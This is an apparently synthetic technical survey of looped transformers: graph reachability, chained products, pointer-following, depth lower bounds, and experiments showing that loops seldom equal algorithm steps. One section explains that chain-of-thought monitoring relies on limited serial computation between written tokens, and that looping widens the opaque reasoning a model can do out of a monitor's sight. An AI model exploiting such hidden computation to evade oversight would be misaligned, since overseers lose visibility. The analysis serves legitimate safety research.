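# Looped transformers that compute several algorithm steps per iteration

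## Looped transformers and the idea that one loop is one step

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies one block of layers several times, with the same weights each time. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most present language models, sends its input once through a stack of layers that each have their own weights. Looping lets a small network compute for longer. It also suggests a simple account of how the network works, in which each pass does one step of the reasoning. This account has a respectable basis in theory, but there is a good deal of recent evidence that trained networks often don't work this way.

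### What a loop is

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols. It keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each position in the sequence. Each layer first uses attention to add information from other positions to each vector, in proportions that depend on how well the vectors match. A feed-forward network then processes each vector separately and adds the result to it. A layer processes all positions at the same time, so it can carry out many operations in parallel, but an operation that needs the result of another generally has to happen in a later layer.

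Write h(t) for all the vectors together after t passes, e for the vectors that stand for the input tokens, and F for the repeated block. Then a looped transformer computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

and an output layer turns the last h into an answer. Each application of F is a loop, or iteration. Weight tying is the use of the same weights at every loop; a transformer with separate weights in each layer is untied. Designs differ in how e enters. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, compare two existing kinds: one starts from zero and adds e to the state again before every pass, while the other starts from e and never looks at the input afresh.

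Three numbers describe the size of a looped transformer: the layers in the block, the loops, and their product, the unrolled depth. A block of 4 layers looped 6 times has an unrolled depth of 24. It performs as much computation as an untied 24-layer network but has a sixth of the layer weights. *Inside the Loop* (2026) compares two looped models, 4×8 and 2×16, with an untied 32-layer model, and all three take about 329 minutes to train on the same hardware. The 2×16 model runs twice as many loops as the 4×8 model at the same unrolled depth. This is a problem for the idea that one loop is one step of reasoning, because it would mean that a designer could double the number of steps by halving the block, without adding depth.

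*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes full-stack looping, which runs the whole transformer and then repeats it, from per-layer looping, which repeats each layer several times before moving to the next. It also tests looping only the attention or only the feed-forward part. Under per-layer looping, there is no point at which the whole network has run three times, so it is hard to say what "the third step" would refer to. Most of the evidence on steps per loop concerns full-stack looping.

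### Steps in a row and steps side by side

An algorithm step is one operation of a stated reference procedure, such as following one edge of a graph. The procedure must be stated because the same problem can usually be solved by several, and a single step of one procedure may do as much as many steps of another.

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and graph connectivity is the task of deciding which pairs of nodes have a path between them. When edges have a direction, the task is usually called reachability. The distance between two nodes is the smallest number of edges on a path from one to the other, and the diameter is the largest distance between two connected nodes. Ten nodes in a row, each linked to the next, have diameter 9, while ten nodes all linked to one another have diameter 1. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye,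 Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses test graphs made of two such rows or two such clusters, separate from each other. For a graph in several pieces, it uses the diameter of the widest piece.

One way to check whether the two ends of the row are connected is to start at one end and follow one edge at a time. This takes nine steps, and each must wait for the previous one to finish. Repeated squaring, or doubling, takes only four rounds. Every node keeps a list of the nodes it can reach, starting with its neighbours, and in each round it adds the lists of all the nodes on its own list. The lists cover distance 1 at first, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 after successive rounds. Doubling does far more work in total than following the edges one by one, but it does most of it in parallel.

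The other running example is an ordered product. Multiplying two shuffles of five cards means doing one after the other, which gives a single combined shuffle, and the order matters. The task is to find the product of eight shuffles. The obvious procedure keeps a running result and multiplies in one more shuffle at a time, which takes seven multiplications in a row. Alternatively, one can combine neighbours, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two. This also takes seven multiplications (4 + 2 + 1), but only three rounds. Both procedures give the same result because the placement of brackets doesn't affect the product as long as the order stays the same. Such a tree of combinations is called a parallel scan.

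Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. For the eight shuffles, it is seven with the first procedure and three with the second. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate it for a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple nonlinear function, which gives a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds of pairwise addition and applies the function, which adds 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, which adds 3. The total depth is 9, although the network performs 47 operations.

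Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a function as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it, so a problem may have much less depth than the procedure people would use to solve it by hand. This is the main reason that the number of loops may not match the number of steps in that procedure. But under conjectures that complexity theorists widely believe, some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no shallow ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning under uncertainty as an example.

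### Where the one-step reading comes from

Part of the appeal comes from networks that people have built by hand. In *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024) set out to show that a looped transformer can execute textbook graph algorithms. By their definition, a network simulates an algorithm if it can reproduce each step exactly. For every input to a step, encoding the input, running the network once and decoding the output must give the same result as the step itself.

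The main case is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes from a starting node by repeatedly visiting the nearest unvisited node and checking whether it offers its neighbours a shorter route. The network's state is a table. The top row holds variables for the whole computation, such as the current node and a "finished" flag. Every other row belongs to one node and holds its best distance so far, the previous node on the route, and whether the algorithm has visited it. Spare columns hold intermediate results. Some attention heads multiply their result by the graph's table of edges, which gives the network direct access to the graph. The block runs repeatedly until the flag turns on. It has 17 layers and 3 attention heads, and its width does not grow with the graph. Similar constructions handle breadth-first search in 17 layers, depth-first search in 15, and Kosaraju's algorithm, which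 finds the groups of nodes that can all reach one another, in 22.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's construction for Dijkstra's algorithm comes as close to "one loop, one step" as anything in the literature, but each loop is a step of a program they rewrote to suit the network, rather than a step of the textbook algorithm. To fit everything into a single loop, they had to unroll the loops inside Dijkstra's algorithm. Finding the nearest unvisited node takes a number of passes that grows with the size of the graph, and flags stop the rest of the program from changing anything during that search. One visit to a node therefore takes many loops. However, the network compares all of a node's neighbours in a single pass, while the textbook version checks them one after another.

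Finite numerical precision also limits how many nodes the constructed network can tell apart and how large a number it can handle. Beyond those limits, it may give a wrong answer or never stop. More importantly, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis argue that training would struggle to find these weights. The algorithm relies on sharp decisions, such as whether one distance is smaller than another, which the network can only approximate with very steep slopes. The closer the approximation, the narrower the region of good weights and the harder it is for training to reach. They suspect that when training does find a solution that carries over to new cases, it may be a different algorithm that avoids this kind of branching.

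The other source is a proof about chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning one token at a time, taking each token as further input before generating the next. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a kind of loop that yields one token per pass. It proves that for any ordinary transformer that writes m tokens before its answer, there is a looped transformer, with only a few more layers and a somewhat larger vector at each position, that gives the same answer after m loops without writing any of those tokens. The looped transformer receives the input followed by m blank tokens, one slot for each token the other model would have written, and fills one slot per loop. A counter tracks the loop number and keeps filled slots from changing. Attention carries the result at one position to the next, and the feed-forward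 part does the conversion that writing a token and reading it back would have done.

So m loops can do the work of m written tokens, but the proof doesn't support treating each loop as one thought. A loop normally updates every position at once, and the counter makes the network update one slot at a time. Because loops can update positions in parallel, Saunshi and colleagues expect looped models to be more powerful than written reasoning. In the same paper, they prove that a one-layer block can multiply eight group elements (such as shuffles) in three loops.

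Both results show that suitable weights exist, but neither involves a network that learned them in training. Nothing in training favors the version that is easiest for a person to follow.

### Four ways the count can mislead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, examine the usual view that loop t performs the t-th step of an iterative computation. Their experiments and those of others suggest at least four ways this view can be false.

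One loop can perform several steps of an algorithm, because a block of several layers can do operations in sequence, and even a single layer may be able to do a compound one. Zhang and colleagues trained small looped networks to compute the running product at every position of a list. In the networks that learned the task, each loop extended the solved part of the list by a roughly constant number of positions. This number was one, two or four, depending on how many loops the network was allowed during training.

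In the doubling procedure for graphs, the first round extends the reach by one edge and the fourth by eight, so the number of edges added per round is not fixed. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which nodes are connected in any graph of diameter up to 3^L, so two layers are enough for the row of ten nodes. Their layers have separate weights, so the result does not by itself cover looped transformers. Saunshi and colleagues did train looped networks, on a task that involves jumping back through a sequence of letters, with each jump depending on where the last one landed. A single layer looped 6 times reached 99.5% accuracy on problems with 32 jumps, where guessing would give about 25%. If it did follow the jumps, it averaged more than five per loop, but the accuracy doesn't show whether it followed them at a steady rate or multiplied its reach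 with each loop.

The number of steps computed per loop matters more as problems get longer. A chain of 64 links takes 64 loops at one link per loop, 16 at four links per loop, and 6 if the distance covered doubles with each loop. A chain of 1,024 links takes 1,024, 256 and 10 loops, respectively.

A network may reach the right answer without ever holding the values that the reference procedure computes along the way. One task in Liang and colleagues' study starts from a number and repeatedly multiplies it by the next number in a list, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. If the modulus is 10 and the last multiplier is 5, the answer is 1 when the value before the last step is even and 6 when it is odd. A network that tracks only whether values are odd or even has taken a lossy shortcut, because it drops distinctions that the answer does not need. With a modulus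 of 50, Liang and colleagues found a looped network that stayed accurate on problems longer than those in its training, although the earlier intermediate values were only weakly recoverable from its internal state. Those values might still have been there in a form that their method of reading the state misses, so this is only indirect evidence of the shortcut.

Once the block maps the state to itself, further loops leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues measure the first loop at which the output at each position takes its final value and keeps it, and networks often reach that point before their last loop. On the simple task of tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, their networks processed at least about one position per loop, however many loops training allowed, so the later loops did nothing. Counting loops would therefore overstate how much reasoning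 such a network does. Some of their networks also lost accuracy when they ran far past the point at which they had solved the problem.

Idle loops make the loop count higher than the number of algorithm steps, and the other three failures make it lower, so the count is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the steps without further evidence about the network in question. In some networks, one loop does carry out one step. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks with exactly as many loops as the list had elements, most of those that learned the task advanced by one position per loop. One of the two designs that Liang and colleagues analyzed picks out the next operation in the list on each pass and applies it to a running value.

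### Why anyone counts

People who monitor AI systems for dangerous plans or deception rely heavily on the written chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify this by noting that an ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of serial computation between written tokens, so long serial reasoning has to pass through text that a person can read. Looping loosens that limit, and the number of loops is an obvious measure of how much. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) take the depth available between readable points in a looped transformer to be the depth of one iteration times the number of loops. Two passes through 60 layers count about the same as one pass through 120, and the design would let a developer run ten. They mention reporting that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, may be a looped transformer.

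The product measures a network's capacity for sequential operations. To convert it into a number of reasoning steps, we also need to know how many steps the network takes per loop.

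## Proofs of how few loops are enough

For many problems that look like long chains, the number of loops a transformer needs can grow with only the logarithm of the chain's length. Several groups have proved this for different tasks, nearly always using doubling or the parallel scan. Their assumptions vary a lot, and some are far from how people build language models.

### Why squaring doubles the reach

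A graph with nodes numbered 1 to n has an n-by-n adjacency matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge leads from node i to node j, and a 0 otherwise. Setting every diagonal entry to 1, as if each node had an edge to itself, gives a matrix A. The 1s in row i of A mark node i and every node that can be reached from it along one edge.

Multiplying A by itself gives a new table, whose entry in row i and column j is

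(A^2)(i,j) = A(i,1)·A(1,j) + A(i,2)·A(2,j) + … + A(i,n)·A(n,j)

The term for a node m is 1 if m is within one edge of i and j is within one edge of m, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is positive exactly when j is within two edges of i. The same argument works for any power. If a positive entry of A^k means "within k edges", then an entry of A^k times A^k is positive exactly when some node m is within k edges of i and j is within k edges of m. If j is within 2k edges of i, the shortest path between them contains such a node, and if j is further away, no such node exists, so squaring doubles the reach. The self-loops are needed because without them A^2 would mark only pairs connected by a walk of exactly two edges, and in a row of nodes it would miss direct neighbours.

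For the row of ten nodes, a network that starts with each node reaching only itself and multiplies by A once per loop needs nine loops, or eight if the edges are already in its state at the start. Squaring A repeatedly is another form of the doubling procedure and takes four loops. Cubing takes two, because the reach grows to 3 and then to 9, which is exactly the distance between the ends of the row.

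Attention can square a matrix because taking weighted sums of other positions' vectors is a matrix product. Suppose there is one token per node, and each token's vector contains that node's row of the current matrix, which lists the nodes it can reach. If token i attends to the nodes on its list and copies their lists, it receives row i of the squared matrix. Attention weights add up to one, so the token receives an average of the lists instead of a sum, but the average is positive in the same places.

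Cubing needs only a small change, which is to have token i attend to every token whose list overlaps with its own. If all lists have reach r, two lists overlap when their nodes are at most 2r apart, and copying those lists brings in nodes up to 3r away. This tripling matches the diameter limit of 3^L that Ye and colleagues prove for L layers. The method works in this form only on undirected graphs, because in a directed graph two nodes can both reach a third without either reaching the other.

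A block with several layers multiplies these gains. If each of two layers squares the matrix, each loop multiplies the reach by four, and covering the ten nodes takes two loops.

### Reachability in about log D loops

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit version of this construction. The paper introduces Ouro, a family of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and presents the theorem while discussing why looping might help a model combine facts. Part of the graph is stored in the network's weights, like knowledge from training, and the rest comes with the question. The network has to decide whether a path in the combined graph leads from one node to another.

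Each node has one token, and its vector has two halves of n numbers each. The upper half never changes and marks which node the token stands for. The lower half is the node's list, which at first contains the node itself and its neighbours in the question's part of the graph. A token's list determines which other tokens it attends to. Softmax, the function that turns match scores into attention weights, never gives a weight of exactly zero, so some weight also falls on nodes that aren't on the list. Zhu and colleagues scale the scores to keep this leakage small. For ten nodes, every node on the list gets a weight of at least 0.1, and all the nodes off the list together get at most 0.025. A threshold at 0.05 then sets each entry to exactly 0 or 1. The feed-forward part finishes the loop by adding the edges that the weights hold. In short:

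new list = old list, or anything on the lists of nodes on the old list, or stored edges

Let D be the largest distance from any node to a node it can reach. Zhu and colleagues prove that one layer with one attention head answers every reachability question after 1 + log₂ D loops, rounding the logarithm up, and that further loops leave the answer unchanged. For ten nodes in a row, this gives five loops. The extra loop loads the stored edges, so four are enough if the question supplies the whole row.

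Even in this construction, the loop number doesn't determine the exact distance covered. The proof guarantees that after loop t the lists contain every node within 2^(t−1) edges and only reachable nodes, but they may also include nodes further away. For example, edges from the question come into use earlier than edges from the weights.

In the current version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues point out that the theorem's assumptions differ from their language models. In the theorem, every token can attend to every other, while in the language models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The theorem also uses the threshold in place of the normalization in ordinary transformers, and it takes its input as ready-made rows of the matrix instead of a list of edges. The loop count does not include converting the list into rows. They also write that the result does not by itself explain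 why their models do better than unlooped ones. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a looped layer can double its reach, but hardly any evidence that Ouro does so.

The width and weights of this network also depend on the number of nodes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a transformer that handles graphs of every size with a single set of weights. It has 17 layers that run once, a block of 2 layers that runs log₂ n times (rounded up) for n nodes, and a final layer. The input is the adjacency matrix, written as n² tokens, followed by n³ blank tokens for working space. Each of the n² tokens records, for a pair of nodes i and j, whether a path leads from i to j, and each blank token stands for a triple of nodes i, k and j. In each loop, the first layer marks a triple if there are paths from i to k and from k to j, and the second marks a pair if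 any of its triples is marked. Together, the two layers again compute a matrix product, using many small tokens instead of a few wide ones.

For 128 nodes, this takes seven loops, or 32 layers, and about 2.1 million blank tokens. The longest possible path in such a graph has 127 edges, so the network would cover an average of 18 edges per loop. The number of loops depends only on the number of nodes, so a compact graph gets as many loops as a long row of the same size. Merrill and Sabharwal also idealize attention by assuming that a token divides its attention evenly among its best matches and gives none to the rest.

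### A whole search front per step

Another proof covers continuous thought, in which a language model feeds its output vector back in as the next input without turning it into a word. Each step extends the search by only one edge but follows every branch at once. Unlike a loop, continuous thought adds one new vector at each step and leaves the earlier positions unchanged. *Emergence of Superposition*, a later paper on how such networks learn, describes the task, which gives the model a directed graph, a starting node and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable.

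*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can solve directed graph reachability with D continuous thoughts on a graph of diameter D. A single thought encodes many search traces at once, so the next step can extend all of them by one edge. For fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps as words, the best construction known at the time needed on the order of n² steps on a graph with n vertices. The paper leaves open whether written reasoning needs that many.

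A full binary tree with nine levels below the root has 1,022 edges. Checking the edges one by one could take 1,022 steps, while the continuous thoughts take nine and squaring takes four loops. The last of the nine thoughts covers 512 edges at once. That counts as 512 algorithm steps if the reference procedure checks edges one by one, but as one step if it searches outwards level by level.

### Chained products

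The parallel scan works like doubling, but on a list. Suppose positions 1 to 8 hold x1 to x8. In the first round, each position multiplies in the value one place to its left, so position 8 holds x7·x8. In the second round, each position multiplies in the value two places to its left. Position 6 already holds x5·x6, so position 8 gets the product of x5 to x8. In the third round, position 8 multiplies in the value four places to its left, which completes the product of all eight. Every other position then also holds the product of all elements up to and including its own. This takes the same three rounds as the tree of combinations, but 17 multiplications (7 + 6 + 4) instead of 7.

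The method works for regular languages as well as shuffles. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. Each symbol corresponds to a small table that gives the next state for every current state. Two consecutive tables combine into one of the same size, and the grouping doesn't matter, so a model can track the state by combining tables in a tree instead of processing one symbol at a time.

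A looped transformer uses the same weights in every round, but the distance to look back changes, so the block has to compute which positions take part in the current round. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by proving that seven fixed layers can divide small whole numbers and find the remainder. They then prove that for every regular language there is a transformer with a block of 8 layers, looped log₂ n times (rounded up), and 9 final layers that recognizes strings of any length n. For 1,024 symbols, this means ten loops and 89 layers in total. With separate weights in each layer, their construction takes 4 layers per round, or 45 in total, because each layer can have its round number built in.

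For Saunshi and colleagues' one-layer block, which multiplies group elements, the number of loops also grows with log n.

### Following pointers

Both of these methods do more work than the sequential ones, but there is a task on which doubling is almost free. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define k-hop induction heads on a sequence of letters, such as

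b a e b c a b e b d e a

One hop from the last letter leads to the "b" right after the previous "a". A second hop leads from that "b" to the "c" right after the previous "b". Every position has exactly one place to hop to. Once each position has a pointer to that place, it can repeatedly replace its pointer with the one stored there, so that the pointer spans two hops, then four, then eight.

Sanford and colleagues prove that log₂ k + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough for k hops, so seven layers are enough for 32 hops. Their transformer has one attention head, attends only to earlier positions, and has a width that does not grow with the length of the sequence. The proof allows any function at all for the processing at each position, and the layers have separate weights. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped transformer can imitate an unlooped one that has few distinct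 layers, with a small increase in size. They use this to obtain a one-layer looped transformer for the same task, which they call p-hop, and describe its depth as nearly optimal.

They also trained networks on p-hop, using sequences of 256 letters from an alphabet of four. All of the networks in the table below have six layers in total.

| Layers in block × loops | Accuracy at 16 hops | Accuracy at 32 hops | Average hops per loop, if it makes all 32 |
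|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 5.3 |
| 2 × 3 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 10.7 |
| 3 × 2 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 16 |
| 6 × 1 (no looping) | 99.9% | 99.6% | 32 |

The number of hops per loop varies by a factor of three among the looped networks, but their accuracy hardly differs. Accuracy here depends on total depth. Without looping, one layer reaches 49% at 32 hops, two layers reach 59% and three reach 73%. The six-layer networks are one layer shallower than Sanford and colleagues' construction for 32 hops, so that construction is probably not the shallowest possible, or the networks learned something else.

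### How far the loop count can fall

Sanford and colleagues argue that no method can avoid the logarithm as long as the network is narrow. They relate transformers to Massively Parallel Computation, a model of a computer cluster in which many machines, each too small to hold the whole input, work separately and then exchange messages in rounds. A transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate a protocol of R rounds, and a cluster can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its layers.

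The first direction gives a transformer with depth of order log D that finds the connected components of any graph in which each component has diameter at most D. Its width can grow as slowly as any fixed positive power of the graph's size, however small.

The second direction gives the lower bound, which depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. The conjecture is that no such cluster can tell one ring of N nodes from two separate rings of N/2 nodes each in fewer than order log N rounds. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so nothing local distinguishes them. If the conjecture is true, any transformer that decides connectivity on graphs with diameter up to D needs depth of at least order log D, provided that its width times its number of attention heads stays below D^(1−ε) for some positive ε, and that D is at least a fixed power of the input length. The same kind of bound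 holds for k-hop.

A looped transformer is a special case of an unlooped one, so the bound applies to it too, with depth counted across all loops. If the block has a fixed number of layers, the number of loops must also grow with log D. The bound allows constant-factor improvements, such as tripling instead of doubling or putting more layers in the block. It holds for any weights, including trained ones, so it is more useful than the constructions for interpreting a trained network.

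The condition on width matters because, with a long enough vector and unlimited computation at each position, a single position could gather the entire input and work out the answer by itself. Real feed-forward layers can do only a limited amount of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer whose width grows at most polynomially with the input stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Under standard conjectures, neither connectivity nor the hardest regular languages are in TC⁰, so making up for the missing loops with width would take more than polynomial width.

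### What the shortcut costs

The theorems are about the number of loops, and each loop can take a great deal of work. Squaring a matrix for n nodes in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. With 1,000 nodes, that is a billion per loop, or ten billion over ten loops. If the graph has 5,000 edges, a search from one starting node takes 5,000 checks, one per edge. Squaring answers the question for every pair of nodes, but searching from all 1,000 nodes would do the same with 5 million checks, 1/2,000 as many operations as squaring.

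The lists also take up space. For a graph of n nodes, Zhu and colleagues' construction needs 2n numbers per token, so 1,000 nodes require a width of 2,000. Merrill and Sabharwal's would need a billion blank tokens for the same graph. Zhu and colleagues note that their proof doesn't show that this much width is necessary, and Sanford and colleagues' connectivity result uses less.

The network size needed to compute several steps per loop depends on how compactly the network can represent their combined effect. A pointer that leads back 16 hops takes no more space than one that leads back a single hop, and a combined state table is the same size as the table for one symbol. But a node's list of everything within 16 edges can be far longer than its list of neighbours. This matters little on small problems, since ten nodes need a width of 20. Shortcuts are therefore most practical on the small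 synthetic tasks that researchers usually train on, and it is unclear whether a network would still use them on larger ones.

### Problems with no known shortcut

For some problems, nobody knows a compact way to write down the combined effect of many steps. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time polynomial in the input length n, and NC is the class that polynomially many processors can solve in parallel in time that grows only as a power of log n. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, in the sense that if any of them were in NC, all of P would be. Most researchers believe that NC and P differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that if NC and P differ, a transformer whose depth grows only as a power of log n cannot solve any P-complete problem. Their examples include computing the output of a logic circuit and deciding whether a set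 of Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if a and b, then c", can all hold.

Rules with a single condition are easy to shortcut. "If a then b" and "if b then c" combine into "if a then c", which has the same form, and the whole problem is reachability. This doesn't work for rules with two conditions, because combining them can produce longer rules. "If a and b, then c" and "if c and d, then e" combine into "if a and b and d, then e", which has three conditions. Further combinations can add more, and the number of possible sets of conditions grows exponentially with the number of facts.

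On problems like these, the number of loops has to track the length of the longest chain much more closely. The conjecture still allows more than one step per loop. For example, a block of eight layers might evaluate eight levels of a logic circuit in one pass, computing all the gates in each level at the same time. But the conjecture rules out a loop count that grows only logarithmically. The same holds for planning under uncertainty, the example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, if it has no shallow solution.

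### Loops compared with written steps

Saunshi and colleagues proved that m loops can replace m written tokens, but left open how much more the loops could do. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) represent a computation as a graph of operations, with an arrow from each operation to those that use its result. They prove that it is enough for the number of written tokens to be proportional to the size of the graph, or for the number of loops to be proportional to its depth. The tree of multiplications for eight elements has size seven and depth three. The looped network's width and number of parameters grow with the size of the graph, and the theorem allows a different network for every input length.

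The difference between loops and written tokens is clearest when there are few steps. A transformer that writes on the order of log n tokens stays within TC⁰, the same class as a fixed-depth transformer that writes none. With that many loops, it can recognize every regular language and solve connectivity. Xu and Sato extend the comparison to higher powers of log n, assuming that the corresponding circuit classes differ. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens to make k hops unless it is very wide.

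Xu and Sato also trained both kinds of model. On products of 64 elements from a group in which order matters, the looped network had 0.8% accuracy with four loops, about the level of guessing, and 100% with six, the base-2 logarithm of 64. The model that wrote out its steps was still at 0.8% with 16 steps and reached 100% with 32. On connectivity with 32 nodes, two loops already gave 80.8%, so some of the accuracy is easy to get. Four loops gave 95.8% and six gave 99.0%, while written reasoning reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. The results were less favourable to looping on edit distance, the smallest total weight of edits that change one string into another, where eight loops reached 90.7% and 64 written steps reached 94.8%.

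These comparisons somewhat favor looping. A loop recomputes every position, while a written step computes one new position and reuses stored results for the others, so a loop does much more arithmetic. Xu and Sato justify counting them equally by arguing that the two take similar time on parallel hardware. They also trained the written reasoning to follow sequential algorithms, which probably made it hard to compress. In written reasoning, a model can also choose its tokens at random. Under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, Xu and Sato prove that this lets written reasoning approximate certain counts that loops without randomness cannot.

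Still, a loop can do more than a written token. On the group products, six loops did what took the written version between 17 and 32 steps.

### From possible weights to trained ones

Suppose someone trains a network with nine loops on the ten nodes in a row. Following one edge per loop gives the right answer on every example, and so does squaring, which finishes after four or five loops and leaves the answer unchanged after that. If both methods fit the training data perfectly, the training loss alone doesn't favor either, and neither do the theorems, which only establish how few loops would be enough. Which method the network learns may depend on which is easier to reach from random starting weights, or on how many loops the designer allows.

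Training gives a different result when the network is too shallow for the slow method. Sanford and colleagues trained unlooped transformers with two to six layers on up to 16 hops, in sequences of 100 letters. The six-layer networks did well on up to 16 hops, the five-layer ones on up to 8 and the four-layer ones on up to 4. Each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops, as the theorem predicts, and the attention patterns closely matched intermediate pointers in the construction. So gradient descent can find pointer doubling, at least when six layers have to cover 16 hops. In Merrill and Sabharwal's training runs on chained products, the depth needed was likewise proportional to the logarithm of the length. Neither experiment gave the networks enough depth to go step by step on the longest problems they solved, so the results don't show what a network does when it has loops to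 spare. Sanford and colleagues leave open the theory of how training finds such solutions.

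## Experiments on chained products: the training budget sets the steps per loop

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of what a looped network learns when it has more loops than a shortcut needs. They trained about 170 small networks, most of them looped, and varied the number of training loops while keeping the task and the block the same. On chained products, the networks worked through the list at a steady speed, usually close to the slowest that would let them finish in the loops they had.

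### The task

Each input is a list of elements g1, g2, …, gn, and at every position i the network has to output the product of the first i elements. It sees the whole list from the first loop, so it is free to combine any elements in any order. Training scores every position, so the network has to produce all the intermediate products, unlike a network that takes a lossy shortcut of the kind Liang and colleagues looked for. The results may therefore not carry over to tasks where only the final answer is scored.

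The elements come from a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, where every member has another that undoes it and the placement of brackets doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues used four groups:

| Group | Members | Number of members | Pairs to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | minutes on a clock, combined by adding (45 + 30 = 15) | 60 | 3,600 |
| S4 | all shuffles of four cards | 24 | 576 |
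| A5 | shuffles of five cards that take an even number of swaps | 60 | 3,600 |
| S5 | all shuffles of five cards | 120 | 14,400 |

The groups also differ in what a shallow network can compute. In Z60 the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so a position can add up everything before it at once. S4 breaks down into a few stages in which the order doesn't matter, so a network of fixed depth can compute its products at any length. A5 and S5 don't break down this way, and under standard conjectures no fixed-depth transformer can compute their products at every length. The parallel scan works for all four groups.

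The looped blocks had two or four layers and at most about 25 million parameters. In the main runs, the networks received no information about positions. Training began with lists of up to 4 elements and moved on to 8, 16 and 32. The training loop budget was either a fixed multiple of the list length n (2n, n, n/2 or n/4 loops) or about log₂ n + 3 loops, which is 8 for a list of 32.

### When an answer stops changing

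The network's output layer can run after every loop instead of only after the last. This gives a provisional answer at each position, and Zhang and colleagues write τ(n, i) for the loop at which the answer at position i settles for good. They compute it only for inputs that the network solves. The largest τ over all positions is the number of loops the network needed for the whole list, and the way this number grows with n suggests which procedure the network follows:

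| Procedure | 8 elements | 16 elements | 32 elements | 64 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth shortcut (for example, 5 loops) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Parallel scan, one round per loop | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| One position per loop | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Four positions per loop | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

In the last two rows, a boundary between solved and unsolved positions, called the computation frontier, moves along the list. Its speed v is the number of positions it advances per loop, so a list of n elements takes about n/v loops. On short lists, a fast frontier is hard to tell from a scan, as the columns for 8 and 16 elements show. Mapping the solved positions after each loop helps distinguish them, because a scan doubles the solved stretch at the start of the list every round, while a frontier adds the same number of positions every loop.

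Simpler tests can miss all this. One common test skips a loop and checks whether the answer changes. But once the state has settled, skipping a loop makes no difference, whatever the network did earlier. In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped networks that were all perfect at the training lengths but ranged from 0 to 100% accuracy on longer inputs. In the 50 networks that solved enough of the longer inputs, skipping a single loop never spoiled a solved answer, so the test did not distinguish networks that generalized well from those that generalized badly.

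To check τ itself, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even) and revealed the i-th bit only at loop i. These networks had to go one position per loop, and τ grew by exactly 1.00 per extra bit. Networks with a fixed number of loops served as the control for shortcuts. Their τ grew by about 0.4 loops per bit, rather than staying flat, over the narrow range of lengths they solved. No control network was known to run a scan, so nobody has checked the predicted logarithmic pattern on a real example. τ also measures when the answer becomes readable, which may be later than when the network computes it.

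### Speed against budget

The results are clearest for S4, and the following table shows them. Every network in the table has the same two-layer block, and the last column is 32 divided by the measured speed.

| Loops allowed in training for n elements | Median speed v (positions per loop) | Loops allowed for 32 elements | Loops needed for 32 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 | 64 | 63 |
| n | 1.00 | 32 | 32 |
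| n/2 | 2.00 | 16 | 16 |
| n/4 | 4.00 | 8 | 8 |

Only two to four networks stand behind each row, but they agree closely. The speeds for the smallest budget ranged from 3.60 to 4.00, and those for the largest from 0.51 to 0.52. Across 23 networks and eight levels of demand, Zhang and colleagues found that speed was proportional to the training length divided by the training loops, raised to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. A power of 1 would mean exact proportionality. They call this the budget law:

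v ≈ n / T, where T is the number of loops allowed in training for n elements.

One network uses 63 loops and another uses 8 to do the same 31 multiplications. Counting each loop as one reasoning step would wrongly suggest that the first network does about eight times as much reasoning. A loop can also do less than one step, since the network with the largest training budget takes two loops for each position.

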